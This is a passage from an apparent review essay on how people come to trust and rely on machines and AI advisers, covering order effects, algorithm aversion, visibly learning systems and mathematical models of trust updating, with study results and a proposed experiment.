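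Measures taken at the end avoid this problem, but in this study they gave conflicting results. Experts with the good start estimated the classifier's accuracy as clearly higher than those with the bad start did. On a final trust questionnaire, however, the effect of order fell just short of significance (p = 0.055) and was not significantly larger for experts than for novices. Nourani and colleagues measured trust but did not give people a decision in which they could rely on the classifier.

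In experiments with robots, a single trust rating at the end of a run can hide earlier changes and may mostly reflect how the run began or ended. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, found that drops in a robot's reliability affected both people's trust and their switching between autonomy modes. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, then measured trust during the run to avoid the problem with a single final rating.

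Yanco, who worked on this later research, gives some details of it in *Designing Robots for Humans*. Twelve people took part in one experiment, and 16 in a version where the robot gave feedback. They had to follow the correct path, avoid obstacles and do some side tasks, and their pay depended on how well they did. The researchers made the robot unreliable early, midway or late in the run, so the total amount of unreliability seems to have been about equal in each case.

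An early drop in reliability affected trust during the run differently from a middle or late one. Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, summarise Desai as finding that early unreliability had a greater effect. But Yanco's chart of real-time trust shows the area under the trust curve, which adds up a person's trust over the whole run. If trust recovers slowly, an early failure can reduce this area more than a late one because it keeps trust low for more of the run, even when trust has fully recovered by the end.

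The robot experiments also measured reliance by how much control people chose to give the robot. Feedback from the robot led people to divide control better and switch modes more often, but did not change their trust. In the 2012 experiment, a regression analysis suggested that people's trust was tied more closely to their own actions than to the robot's performance. If so, the robot's successes and failures would explain only part of their trust.

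### Whether the order changes what people do

In another experiment, Nourani and colleagues studied how the order in which people saw a tool's strengths and weaknesses affected their decisions. They gave 110 students a tool that searched 30 cooking videos for actions and objects, such as someone cutting a carrot. The students used it to decide whether kitchen staff were following a list of rules. Four of the rules concerned things the tool recognised well, and four concerned things it often got wrong. About half the students started with the tool's strengths and the rest with its weaknesses. Some students in each group also saw explanations of the tool's results.

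Students who started with the tool's strengths gave more wrong answers about the rules, which the researchers attribute to over-reliance. The order accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in wrong answers. Students who started with the weaknesses later underestimated how well the tool recognised the things it was good at, and the explanations did not correct this. They were also less sure of their estimates. The two groups' estimates for the things the tool was bad at did not differ significantly.

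The students chose their own searches, so two people working through the same rules could see different numbers of errors, and the totals were only roughly equal. The evidence of reliance is also indirect, since it comes from the wrong answers and from what students said about using the explanations. If a bad start had put students off the tool, they might also have searched less, but the number of searches per rule did not differ significantly.

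Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, criticised the video experiment because the students chose what to inspect and could not correct the tool. They ran two larger experiments, with 713 people in total. In the first, 359 people saw 40 blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly marked where an image classifier had found a face. Participants had six seconds to accept the box or move it. The box was right in 60 per cent of the photographs overall for everyone, but its accuracy rose from 40 per cent in the first half to 80 per cent in the second for one group, fell from 80 to 40 per cent for another, and stayed at 60 per cent for the rest.

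At the end, the three groups gave the classifier almost the same ratings for accuracy and trustworthiness. On a seven-point scale, the average was 3.06 if its accuracy had risen, 3.11 if it had stayed the same and 3.13 if it had fallen. But the groups differed slightly in how much they relied on it. When a photograph was hard to judge and the classifier's box was wrong, people's final box overlapped it by 19 per cent on average if the classifier's accuracy had risen, compared with 24 per cent in the other two groups. There was no such difference for easy photographs. A bad start seems to have made people slightly less willing to accept a doubtful box.

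This is the cleanest test of an order effect among these experiments, because the totals were equal, the trust ratings came at the end and the researchers also recorded reliance. It found a small effect, but the 40 photographs took at most four minutes, and people may need longer than that to stop checking a machine.

The insect and photograph results suggest that a first impression may have most influence when people can judge the machine's output but are not sure of their judgment. Order made a difference to the insect experts and to people looking at hard photographs. It made no difference to the insect novices, who could not see the classifier's errors, or to people looking at easy photographs, who did not need its help.

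### Recovery after a bad start

Tolmeijer and colleagues studied trust over a longer period, with three sessions two days apart. Twice per session, each of the 201 participants had to find the one home among 12 listings that met a set of requirements. They could search by hand or ask a system for a suggestion. The suggestions within a session were either all correct or all incorrect, and the eight groups covered every possible sequence of correct and incorrect sessions. The researchers measured trust after each session and recorded whether people asked for suggestions and whether they submitted them.

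People whose only good session came first reported more trust on average than those whose only good session came last. But this comparison again averaged trust over all the sessions, which favours an early success. Someone whose trust rating always equalled the share of good sessions so far would average 0.61 if the good session came first and 0.11 if it came last.

The results for people with two good sessions fit the early-correctness view less well. The same calculation gives 0.89 if the bad session came last and 0.39 if it came first, but average trust did not differ significantly between any of the three orders. People whose first session was bad gained trust after the second session and more after the third, perhaps because they could see the system improving. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference between the orders, but it did show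 that trust can recover after a bad first session.

Whether people submitted a suggestion depended mostly on the current session. Those who asked for one submitted it 62 per cent of the time in good sessions and 15 per cent in bad ones, which makes sense because they could check it against the requirements first. Earlier sessions had some influence too. In the two tasks of a good third session, people who had had two bad sessions submitted 67 and 73 per cent of the suggestions they asked for, compared with 84 and 89 per cent for people whose sessions had all been good.

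Asking for a suggestion may be a better sign of a lasting impression, because people ask before they know whether the suggestion will be any good. In the group with three bad sessions, the share who asked fell from 54 per cent in the first task to 29 per cent in the last. In the group with one bad session followed by two good ones, it rose from 54 to 69 per cent. Small differences between groups mean little, because the share who asked in the first task, before anyone had seen a suggestion, already ranged from 54 to 85 per cent.

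Recent outcomes may also outweigh early ones. In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024), 80 people searched a hidden grid for odd-looking circles alongside a machine searcher. The searcher reported 20, 50 or 100 per cent of the circles it found. Its ability stayed the same for 21 trials at a time for 38 people and changed from trial to trial for the other 42. Everyone rated their trust after each of the 63 trials.

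Both groups worked with the same three levels of ability, and their average trust in each was similar. On a scale from each person's lowest rating to their highest, trust in the weakest, middle and best searcher averaged 0.22, 0.37 and 0.57 when ability changed in blocks, and 0.18, 0.37 and 0.53 when it kept changing. A statistical model predicted the next rating better when it took previous trials into account, especially when ability kept changing, where the typical error fell from 0.097 to 0.067. Dekarske and colleagues think a bias towards recent trials may have contributed. They did not compare a good start with a bad one, and they measured only trust.

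People may also judge a machine afresh if they think it has changed. In Pesenti and colleagues' second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions with the face classifier. It was right 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the time in the first session, depending on the group, and 60 per cent in the second for everyone. Between the sessions, the researchers told people that the model was being updated with users' feedback. The classifier's overall accuracy differed between groups, so their final levels of trust would have differed even if people had weighed both sessions equally. But in the second session the groups agreed with the classifier to almost the same extent, and their final ratings were between 3.34 and 3.43.

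People's opinions of an AI assistant can carry over from one task to another when they aren't told it has been updated. Biswas and colleagues had 240 people use a simulated assistant to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. Its accuracy differed between tasks but stayed the same within each one. A 10-point higher estimate of its accuracy at the end of one task went with a 3 to 4 point higher estimate at the start of the next. Part of this link may exist because some people are optimistic about AI whatever the task. Within a task, people adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as the evidence justified. The researchers measured reliance by whether people accepted the assistant's output or acted independently, and found that it depended mainly on these estimates.

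The experiment resembles the way people now use one language model for many jobs, but it did not test an order effect because it did not rearrange a fixed set of successes and failures. It does suggest that people can form an impression before the first round of a task. People who adjust too slowly give extra weight to their prior beliefs, not necessarily to the first few outcomes. Someone who has seen the assistant make grammar mistakes may therefore doubt its travel plans for a while, even if the first few are good.

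## The view that visible learning earns reliance

A machine that learns on the job will make mistakes early on, and people would be unlikely to trust it if they never forgave mistakes. Some researchers think people do forgive them when they can see the machine learning from them. In this view, people stop relying on a machine that has been wrong because they expect it to keep making the same mistakes. The participant in the Frost Hollow study may have meant something like this when he wrote that trust came quickly if the co-agent learned fast.

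### Why people expect a machine to repeat its mistakes

The idea grew out of research on algorithm aversion, a term that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In the first of their five experiments, 361 people used details from business students' applications to forecast how well the students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same details. Some people first made 15 practice forecasts and saw the right answers, some saw the model's forecasts and the right answers, some did both, and the rest did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

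The model's forecasts were worth $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for people's own. But people who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Three more experiments had the same result. Two were about air travel from US states, and in the third, people chose between the model's forecasts and another person's. In three of these four experiments, the result held even among people who had seen the model do better than the human.

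In all four experiments, seeing the model's forecasts reduced people's confidence in it. In the first, average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing the forecasts of the human, who made larger errors than the model, significantly reduced confidence in the human in only one experiment.

Dietvorst and colleagues also asked people to compare the human's and the model's abilities on a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better). People thought the model was better at weighing information consistently, but that the human was better at learning from mistakes (averages between 3.67 and 3.91) and improving with practice (3.63 to 3.85). The researchers described these questions as exploratory, but suggested that people might accept algorithms more readily if convinced that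 algorithms can learn.

People were right about this particular model, which was a fixed formula and could not learn. But they seem to have overestimated their own ability to learn. In the second experiment, where everyone practised with feedback, their average error fell only from 29.1 percentile points over the 15 practice forecasts to 28.6 over the next ten.

The ratings do not show that doubts about learning caused the aversion. People may simply have expected too much. In the larger air travel experiment, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to give the exact rank of about 30 of the 50 states, when it could get only 6 right. Those who had seen its forecasts expected 15. But practice also halved people's expectations of themselves, from 17 states to 8, without significantly reducing their confidence in their own forecasts, so disappointment alone does not explain why they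 judged the model more harshly. Another possible cause of the aversion is that using an algorithm is less conventional than asking a person. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) examined the role of conventionality in two studies with 1,199 people.

### An adviser that improved over eight rounds

To find out whether learning matters, Berger, Adam and colleagues created an algorithm that got better while people watched (*Watch Me Improve*, 2020). Their 452 participants, recruited online in the United States, played a call centre manager who had to estimate how many calls would come in on a given day. They knew that an average day brought 5,000 calls, and had six clues, such as the day of the week and whether a promotion was running. They did eight practice rounds and then a ninth that partly decided their pay.

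About two thirds of the participants saw an adviser's estimate in every practice round, after giving their own and before learning the true number. The others practised alone and knew only that an adviser would help in the ninth round. The researchers described the adviser as either an industry expert or prediction software, but the estimates were the same either way.

The learning adviser's estimates were off by 12.0 per cent in the first round, then by 7.8, 6.2, 5.5, 5.1, 4.8, 4.6 and finally 4.5 per cent. The non-learning adviser's error fluctuated between 4.5 and 6.3 per cent, and was also 4.5 per cent in the eighth round. The learning adviser was much worse at first and slightly worse overall, with an average error of 6.3 per cent compared with 5.5.

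In the ninth round, everyone gave a first estimate, saw the adviser's estimate and gave a final one. The average weight of advice in the six groups was:

| Adviser | Never seen at work | Seen, not learning | Seen, learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 58.0% | 64.2% | 54.9% |
| Software | 74.6% | 39.9% | 63.6% |

People gave much more weight to the learning software than to the non-learning software, even though the learning software had a worse record. That is hard to explain if people judge software by its first few rounds or by its average error. Visible learning seems to have prevented most of the loss of reliance that came from watching the software make mistakes, but people still gave the most weight to software they had never seen at work.

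People gave less weight to the human expert who learned than to the one who did not, the opposite of the result for the software. Berger and colleagues had expected learning to help only the software, because people already assume that humans can learn. If so, an expert's improvement would tell people little new, and the bad early estimates would still count against the expert.

The fall from 74.6 per cent for unseen software to 39.9 per cent for non-learning software was clearly significant (p < 0.01), and so was the gap between non-learning and learning software (p < 0.05). The gap between the non-learning software and the non-learning expert, the most direct test of algorithm aversion, was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). The software and the expert did not differ significantly when both were learning, or when people had seen neither at work.

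The figures are also noisy, because each person contributed just one weight of advice. Berger and colleagues kept weights below 0 and above 1 because people might have had good reasons for them. Their standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 0.7, which would be impossible if every weight were between 0 and 1. They also removed 184 of the 636 people who finished the experiment, mostly for failing an attention check or for answering too quickly or too slowly.

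The main result has another possible explanation. The researchers gave both advisers the same error in the eighth round so that people who went by the latest result would have no reason to prefer the learner. But the learner had been more accurate in the sixth and seventh rounds, so someone who went by the last three rounds could have preferred it without thinking about learning.

### Whether people have to see the improvement

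If people avoid algorithms because they believe algorithms cannot learn, it might be enough to tell them otherwise. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) describes five experiments in which 1,167 people made financial or healthcare decisions for real payments. People used an algorithm more when it had a "learning" label. Once the advice was accurate enough, further gains in accuracy also increased the use of labelled algorithms more than that of unlabelled ones. The label may have led people to expect the improvement to continue.

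*How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022) presents seven preregistered studies. According to a summary by The Living Library, people trusted an algorithm more, and were more inclined to prefer its predictions to those of humans, when the researchers clearly showed that it could learn from past mistakes. The agreement with Berger's experiment is encouraging because a result that depended on one call centre task and one set of numbers would probably not recur elsewhere.

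But people sometimes judge a machine more harshly because it learns. In *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021) studied how consumers react when an algorithm's error causes a scandal for a brand, and found that they were less forgiving if the algorithm used machine learning or had human-like features. A machine that can learn may seem more responsible for what it does, much as an adult seems more responsible than a child.

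The difference may also come from what people see. Berger's participants watched the errors shrink over eight rounds and could expect to benefit from the improvement in the ninth. A consumer who reads about a brand's failure sees one harmful mistake and no recovery. To that person, "machine learning" describes how the harm happened but gives no evidence that the machine has stopped making the mistake.

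### When steady performance wins

*No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI* (Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues, 2025) compared improving with steady performance in both humans and AI systems. The project involved 905 people in the United Kingdom, including pilot study participants. In three of the experiments, participants said how strongly they would recommend a candidate for a job. Steady candidates were good throughout, while improving candidates started lower and reached the same level, so their overall record was worse, as in Berger's experiment.

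In the first experiment, 208 people judged tattoo artists or tattooing machines by a photograph of early work and one of recent work. They preferred steady performance to improvement by about 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. In the second, 195 people saw graphs of performance in sales, logistics, law and tattoo design, and preferred improvement by about half a point. A later experiment with 391 people used both graphs and photographs for tattoo design and found no significant preference.

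Milczarski and colleagues emphasise a pattern that ran through all three experiments, which is that the advantage of humans over AI was smaller when performance improved. Pooling the results, they estimated the reduction at 0.79 points. This sounds like support for visible learning, but the advantage can shrink because people like the improving AI more or because they like the improving human less. The published estimates make it possible to work out how much higher or lower people rated improving candidates than steady ones:

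| Experiment | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Tattoo photographs | −0.95 | −1.29 |
| Graphs for four kinds of work | +0.88 | +0.19 |
| Tattoo graphs and photographs | +0.43 | −0.75 |

Improvement helped the AI in the graph experiment. In the last experiment, however, most of the reduction came from lower ratings for improving humans, and in the first, improvement lowered ratings for both humans and AIs. The pooled result therefore shows that improvement helps an AI's reputation more than a human's, or harms it less, but not that people generally prefer an AI that has improved to one that was always good.

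It is unclear why steady performance did so well with tattoos. The researchers wondered whether people see tattooing as a matter of talent, but a separate experiment with 52 people did not support this. Participants attributed improvement mostly to learned skill, whatever the job, though they were asked only about human workers. One possible reason is that a bad tattoo stays on the customer's skin, and people may forgive early mistakes more easily when they have no consequences, as in a practice round, than when someone has to live with them.

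These experiments did not measure reliance, because nobody used the AI or followed its advice. People also saw its whole history at once instead of living through the bad period. Someone who waits through several useless cues may be less patient than someone looking at a rising line on a graph.

### Robots that learn in front of people

People who work with a robot have to live through its mistakes, but they sometimes seem to like it better when it learns. *Providing a Robot with Learning Abilities Improves its Perception by Users* found that people tended to prefer a learning robot and rated its capabilities higher, even when it did the task less well. The paper suggests that this is because a learning robot could make a new task feel like less work. As with the prosthetic hand in Parker's thesis, though, this is evidence that people like the robot, not that they rely on it.

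When people taught a robot to recognise objects over five sessions, their trust fell only if the robot forgot objects it had already learned. They did not find the robot very trustworthy even when it used a better learning method, however many sessions they had spent with it, so the ability to learn was evidently not enough to earn their trust.

A robot can also improve without anyone noticing. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to make learning visible. The first is implicit: people watch what the robot does and work out what it has learned. For example, a robot arm learning to assemble a chair might show its teacher two possible movements that both pick up the chair leg correctly but put it in different places. The teacher can infer that the arm has learned to grasp the leg but does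 not yet know where it goes.

The second way is for a program to turn part of what the robot has learned into an explicit signal, for example by highlighting on a screen the places it has learned to reach. Habibian and colleagues conclude that people can teach a robot better and trust it more when designers develop the learning and the signals together.

Frost Hollow showed the co-agent's learning only implicitly. The participant could not see its prediction rising, so he had to notice that the vibrations were coming at more useful moments. He knew how the co-agents learned, which would have helped. Other people may need a clearer sign. In the blurred photograph experiment by Pesenti and colleagues, people whose classifier improved ended up trusting it no more than the other participants did. The photographs were often hard to judge, and the researchers did not say that the classifier was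 learning during the session, so many people may have missed the improvement.

### Why early correctness and learning speed are hard to separate

Berger's experiment seems to contradict the one in which insect experts judged a classifier's labels. Both included a machine that started badly and ended well. The insect experts continued to distrust theirs, while Berger's call centre managers relied on theirs more than on a machine that performed steadily.

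The two systems made very different errors, however. The insect classifier went suddenly from always wrong to always right. The call centre adviser's worst estimate was off by 12 per cent, or about 600 calls on an average day, and its estimates got closer in every round. That steady improvement looks like learning, whereas the classifier's sudden change might look like a run of easier pictures. One insect expert also called the classifier's early mistakes scandalous, and few people would judge an error of 600 calls that harshly.

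The two causes are also tied together by simple arithmetic:

total improvement = error at the start − error at the end

If two machines end up equally accurate, the one that started worse must have improved more. A machine that is right from the start has no room to improve, so people can never see it learn. A researcher therefore cannot vary early errors while keeping both final accuracy and total improvement the same, and can vary only how quickly the machine improves.

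In Frost Hollow, the co-agent that learned faster was also right sooner, so learning speed and early correctness favoured the same partner. The co-agents' early failures were also fairly mild, because they were late or missing cues rather than wrong advice. While the co-agent was silent, the participant could keep counting and was no worse off than if he had been alone. By contrast, a manager who follows an estimate that is off by 600 calls makes a worse decision because of the adviser. Frost Hollow may therefore make early failure look easier to forgive than it would be with a partner that gives confident wrong answers.

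Gietl's diploma thesis at the Technical University of Vienna, *Learning from Demonstrations* (2025), came closer to separating the two causes. In virtual reality, 24 people taught a humanoid robot to pick up objects and put them somewhere else. Gietl varied how well the robot performed before any teaching and how many demonstrations it needed to learn the task. The robot generally made a better impression when it learned quickly, while its initial skill had only indirect effects.

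This result favours learning speed over early correctness, but the sample was small, and Gietl studied qualities such as likeability and perceived intelligence, not reliance. The participants also taught the robot themselves. People who teach a robot may see its progress as their own success, and Gietl found that participants' motivation and confidence as teachers depended on whether the robot learned. Someone who only receives cues from a co-agent does not have this reason to be pleased by its progress.

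Another approach is to keep the final performance the same and vary whether people see the learning. Moorman, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay (2022) planned such a comparison in *Towards Cognitive Robots That People Accept in Their Home*. Some people would watch a care robot download its skills, and others would watch it learn them by trial and error, with or without human help. Everyone would then see the same final performance, followed by nine tests in which they could press a stop button if they expected the robot to fail or felt unsafe. The button measures reliance as well as attitude. But only the learning robots would fail in front of people beforehand, so the design can't separate the effect of seeing early errors from the effect of seeing improvement.

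### An experiment that would separate them

To separate the effects of early correctness and learning speed, an experiment could set the machine's accuracy in the first and last rounds and vary how quickly it improves between them. The call centre task would work well. The adviser would be off by either 6 or 12 per cent in the first three rounds. Its error would then fall evenly, reaching 4 per cent in either round 6 or round 15, and stay there.

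That gives four advisers:

| Error in rounds 1–3 | Round in which error reaches 4% | Average error in rounds 1–15 |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6 | 4.5% |
| 6% | 15 | 5.1% |
| 12% | 6 | 6.1% |
| 12% | 15 | 8.5% |

The researchers would measure the weight of advice and ask for a trust rating in each of rounds 21 to 25. By then everyone would have seen at least five rounds at the final accuracy, so a preference for recent results should matter less than it could have in Berger's experiment.

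If early correctness decides reliance, people should rely more on the two advisers that started at 6 per cent, however quickly they improved. If learning speed decides it, they should rely more on the two that reached 4 per cent by round 6. The most informative comparison is between the adviser that started at 6 per cent and improved slowly and the one that started at 12 per cent and improved quickly, because the slow learner has both the better start and the better average. If people still relied more on the fast learner, neither early correctness nor the average record could explain it.

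Comparing fast and slow learners with the same start is less conclusive, because the fast learner makes smaller errors overall. The researchers could address this by pairing another group with a partner that makes the slow learner's errors, but with those from rounds 4 to 15 shuffled. The start, end and average error would be the same, but the partner wouldn't visibly improve at a steady rate. If people relied more on the unshuffled version, the order of the errors would have to be the cause, most likely because people noticed the trend.

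Another group should work with an adviser that is off by 4 per cent from the first round onward. It would match the pre-trained co-agent that Brenneis and colleagues recommended as a baseline. If people relied on this adviser as much as on the best of the learning advisers, visible learning would make up for a bad start but would not be an advantage in itself.

The experiment would need roughly 135 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between learning and non-learning software. This assumes that each person makes one decision and that weights of advice vary as much as they did in Berger's experiment, which had groups of 89 and 70. Measuring five decisions per person would reduce the number of people needed, but by less than a factor of five, because someone who ignores advice in one round will probably ignore it in the next.

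A version in the Frost Hollow clearing could also test whether the kind of early failure matters. One co-agent would stay silent until it had learned when the wind was coming. Another would learn at the same speed but vibrate at the wrong moments while learning, sending people out of the warm patch for nothing. If people came to rely on the silent one sooner, a learning partner might do better to stay silent until it has something useful to signal, even though its progress would be harder to see.

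## The view that trust follows the whole record

People may simply keep track of a machine's whole record, whether it starts well or improves with practice. In this view, a person has a running estimate of how often the machine is right, which rises with each success and falls with each failure. Researchers have proposed different rules for how the estimate changes, and the rule determines whether early outcomes still matter fifty rounds later.

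### Lee and Moray's model

Lee and Moray used the trust ratings from their juice plant to build a model of how trust changes from trial to trial. Dekarske and colleagues write it as:

trust(t) = φ₁ × trust(t−1) + A₁ × performance(t) + A₁φ₂ × performance(t−1) + A₂ × fault(t) + A₂φ₃ × fault(t−1) + a(t)

t is the trial number, performance is the plant's output, and fault is whether a pump went wrong. The As and φs are constants, and a(t) is random variation. Trust after a trial therefore depends on trust after the previous trial and on the performance and faults in both trials.

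The number φ₁ determines how long the past matters. To see how, suppose that φ₁ is 0.7, ignore what happened in the previous trial, and count each outcome as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

trust(t) = 0.7 × trust(t−1) + 0.3 × outcome(t)

With a fixed step of 0.3, the updating rule produces a recency effect, so trust depends mostly on the machine's recent record. Five trials after a failure, 17 per cent of its effect on trust remains, and after ten trials 3 per cent does. By the end of an experiment with 60 trials, like Lee and Moray's, the first few trials would have no visible effect on trust.

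### Counting successes and failures

Someone who believes that a machine's ability never changes has no reason to forget old outcomes, and would do better to count them all. The Beta model, named after a probability distribution, describes how. It treats what the person expected beforehand as if it were a record of earlier rounds:

belief = (S × p₀ + successes) ÷ (S + all outcomes)

The person starts with an estimate, p₀, and gives it as much weight as S rounds of evidence. The larger S is, the more evidence it takes to change the person's mind.

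Suppose an operator expects a controller to be right 70 per cent of the time and gives this expectation the weight of ten rounds, so p₀ is 0.7 and S is 10. If the controller fails in the first round, the operator's belief drops by 0.064, to 7 ÷ 11, or 0.636. If the controller instead gets eight of the first ten rounds right, belief rises to 0.75, and a failure in the eleventh round lowers it by only 0.036, to 0.714.

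But the early failure counts for no more than the late one in the end, because the formula contains only totals. The table compares the two rules when a controller gets five rounds right and five wrong, starting from a belief of 0.7:

| Rule and order | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, successes first | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Counting, failures first | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
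| Fixed step of 0.3, successes first | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Fixed step of 0.3, failures first | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.85 |

A researcher who stopped either experiment after five rounds would find that the machine's early performance had a large effect on trust. After ten rounds, the effect is gone if people count and reversed if they use a fixed step. Counting fits the final ratings in the blurred photograph experiment, which were nearly equal whatever the order. Neither rule explains why the insect experts still distrusted a classifier after 19 correct labels in a row.

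### How a bad start could last

Counting can still produce a lasting early effect if people stop seeing how the machine performs. Suppose an operator returns to manual control whenever belief is below 0.5, and nobody can tell how the automatic controller would have performed while it was off. After five early failures, belief is 7 ÷ 15, or 0.467, so the operator switches the controller off and never sees the five successes that would have brought belief back to 0.60. An operator who weighs evidence in the same sensible way but sees the successes first never drops below 0.60 and keeps the controller on throughout.

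How often this would happen depends on the machine and on the person's expectations. This operator gives up only if failures at some point outnumber successes by five. If the controller is right 70 per cent of the time, the chance of that ever happening is (0.3 ÷ 0.7)⁵, or about 1.4 per cent. If it is right 60 per cent of the time, the chance is 13 per cent. So bad luck would seldom make this operator give up on a machine with a steady and fairly high success rate.

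An operator with weaker expectations is much more likely to give up on the controller. If S is 2 instead of 10, a single failure in the first round lowers belief to 1.4 ÷ 3, which is also 0.467. Such an operator has a 43 per cent chance of eventually giving up on a controller that is right 70 per cent of the time. Early correctness may therefore matter most for people who start with no firm opinion of the machine.

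The example assumes that the operator loses all the evidence at once, but people often lose only some of it. For instance, *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, by de Véricourt and Gurkan, analyses decisions such as whether a doctor should perform a biopsy after hearing a machine's recommendation. Whatever the machine recommended, the doctor finds out whether the patient was ill only by doing the biopsy. A doctor who overrules a "no" and does the biopsy will therefore learn whether the machine was right, while one who follows the "no" will not.

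In the model, the machine is either better or worse than the doctor, and the doctor keeps updating the probability that it is better. When this probability is high, the doctor does a biopsy only if the machine recommends one. The doctor then sees the machine's correct and false alarms, but never its correct all-clears.

An invented example shows how this can mislead the doctor. A better machine flags 90 per cent of ill patients and 10 per cent of healthy ones, while a worse machine flags 80 and 20 per cent. A correct alarm is only weak evidence that the doctor has the better machine, because both machines flag most ill patients. A false alarm is much stronger evidence of the worse machine, which produces twice as many. If fewer than about 40 per cent of patients are ill, the false alarms outweigh the correct ones on average, and a doctor using the better machine gradually loses faith in it.

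The doctor's belief does not stay low, however. A doctor who has lost faith in the machine does biopsies according to their own judgment, and each one shows whether the machine was right. If the machine is better than the doctor, these results raise the doctor's belief in it until the doctor starts following it again, and the cycle repeats. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle continues forever when few enough patients are ill. They also prove that when enough patients are ill, the doctor may become permanently convinced that a worse machine is better. With the same invented numbers, this can happen if more than about 60 per cent of patients are ill.

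In ESMT Berlin's 2023 press release about the work, *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know*, de Véricourt says mistrust may not be the only reason people regularly overrule machines, as they may never have had the chance to learn how good the machine is.

A person's belief in the machine therefore stays low permanently only if they stop seeing its output, as when an operator runs the pump by hand or someone no longer asks Tolmeijer's home-finding system for suggestions.

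The sharp cut-off at 0.5 may also be unrealistic. In the three-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues, the likelihood that people let the AI answer fell gradually as their estimate of its accuracy fell. Their statistical model, which also allows for self-confidence, implies that someone who delegates 60 per cent of rounds when they estimate the AI's accuracy at 0.7 would still delegate about 49 per cent at an estimate of 0.467. That person would keep collecting evidence and would probably notice if the machine was better than it had first seemed.

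The participant in the Frost Hollow study who wrote about early correctness saw how each cue turned out even when he ignored it, so lost evidence cannot explain what he wrote. But a five-minute trial had only about 15 gusts, so the first few made up a large part of the record. Someone who only counted how many cues the co-agent got right and wrong would also have trusted it more for most of the trial if it had started well.

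### When failures count for more than successes

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reports that failures affect trust more than successes do. Simple counting predicts this too, so it need not reflect a bias against machines. At a belief of 0.7, with S at 10, a success raises the operator's belief by 0.027 and a failure lowers it by 0.064. The failure has more than twice the effect because the operator expected a success. Failures should change people's beliefs more than successes whenever they think the machine is right more often than not.

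To find out whether people give failures extra weight beyond this, Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, used a version of the Beta model in which successes and failures can count differently:

trust = α ÷ (α + β)

Each success raises α by wₛ, and each failure raises β by w_f. If wₛ and w_f are both 1, this is the counting rule, with α starting at S × p₀ and β at S × (1 − p₀).

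They fitted the model to ratings from 39 people in an earlier experiment with four simulated drones. Each person steered the drones with a joystick and looked for threats in the pictures they sent back, but could see only one of the two displays at a time. An automatic detector, which was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, raised the alarm when it found a threat. People rated their trust in the detector after each of 100 trials.

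For most people, the best-fitting w_f was larger than w_s, so failures seemed to carry extra weight. In one illustration, Guo and Yang set w_f at 50 and w_s at 20, so a failure counts 2.5 times as much as a success. Trust in a detector that is right 80 per cent of the time would then settle at about 0.62.

The result can also be read another way, because the ratio of the two weights in the model determines where trust settles. People need not give the same number when they rate their trust in a detector as when they estimate its accuracy. Someone who thinks a detector with 80 per cent accuracy deserves a trust rating of 0.62 will seem to give failures extra weight, even if single failures do not upset them much.

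Giving failures extra weight does not create an order effect, since the final belief still depends only on the total numbers of successes and failures. If a failure counts 2.5 times as much as a success, five of each bring the operator's belief from 0.7 to 0.44 in either order. But the extra weight makes the operator more likely to give up on the machine early. Two failures at the start now count as much as five did without the extra weight, and they lower belief from 0.7 to 0.467.

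Guo and Yang tested how well their model could predict a new person's trust ratings. They gave it that person's ratings from the first ten trials and one more after every tenth trial, along with the detector's successes and failures. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model. Guo and Yang think their model did better partly because most people's trust changed a lot at first and then settled down, which a model with a fixed step size cannot reproduce.

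The researchers had adapted the other models to use only the detector's performance, so the comparison wasn't quite between the original models. The occasional ratings also helped the Beta model. Its typical error fell to 0.059 with a new rating every second trial and rose to 0.085 with one every 25 trials.

The model did not work for everyone. Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three groups, which they called Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers. The first group behaved roughly as the model predicts. The oscillators' trust swung widely throughout, and the disbelievers' trust stayed low however the detector performed. Four of the 39 people gave very low ratings almost every time. Averaging all 39 would hide that the record hardly influenced some of them.

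A single failure can also undo several days of gains. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), people received investment advice from either an algorithm or a human adviser over a series of simulated days. Adoption started at 57.7 per cent for the algorithm and 56 per cent for the human. After the advice failed on day 7, adoption fell back to near its starting level, at 54 per cent for the algorithm and 56 per cent for the human. By day 10 it had recovered to 65 and 58 per cent, a difference that was not significant.

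If the advice had been good on each of the first six days, a plain count of successes and failures would not have returned to its starting point after one failure. To bring it back, the failure would have had to count about 4.4 times as much as each success. But adoption is a decision, and people may have held back for a day out of caution without changing their opinion of the adviser much. The quick recovery fits that explanation.

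### When people change their minds too little

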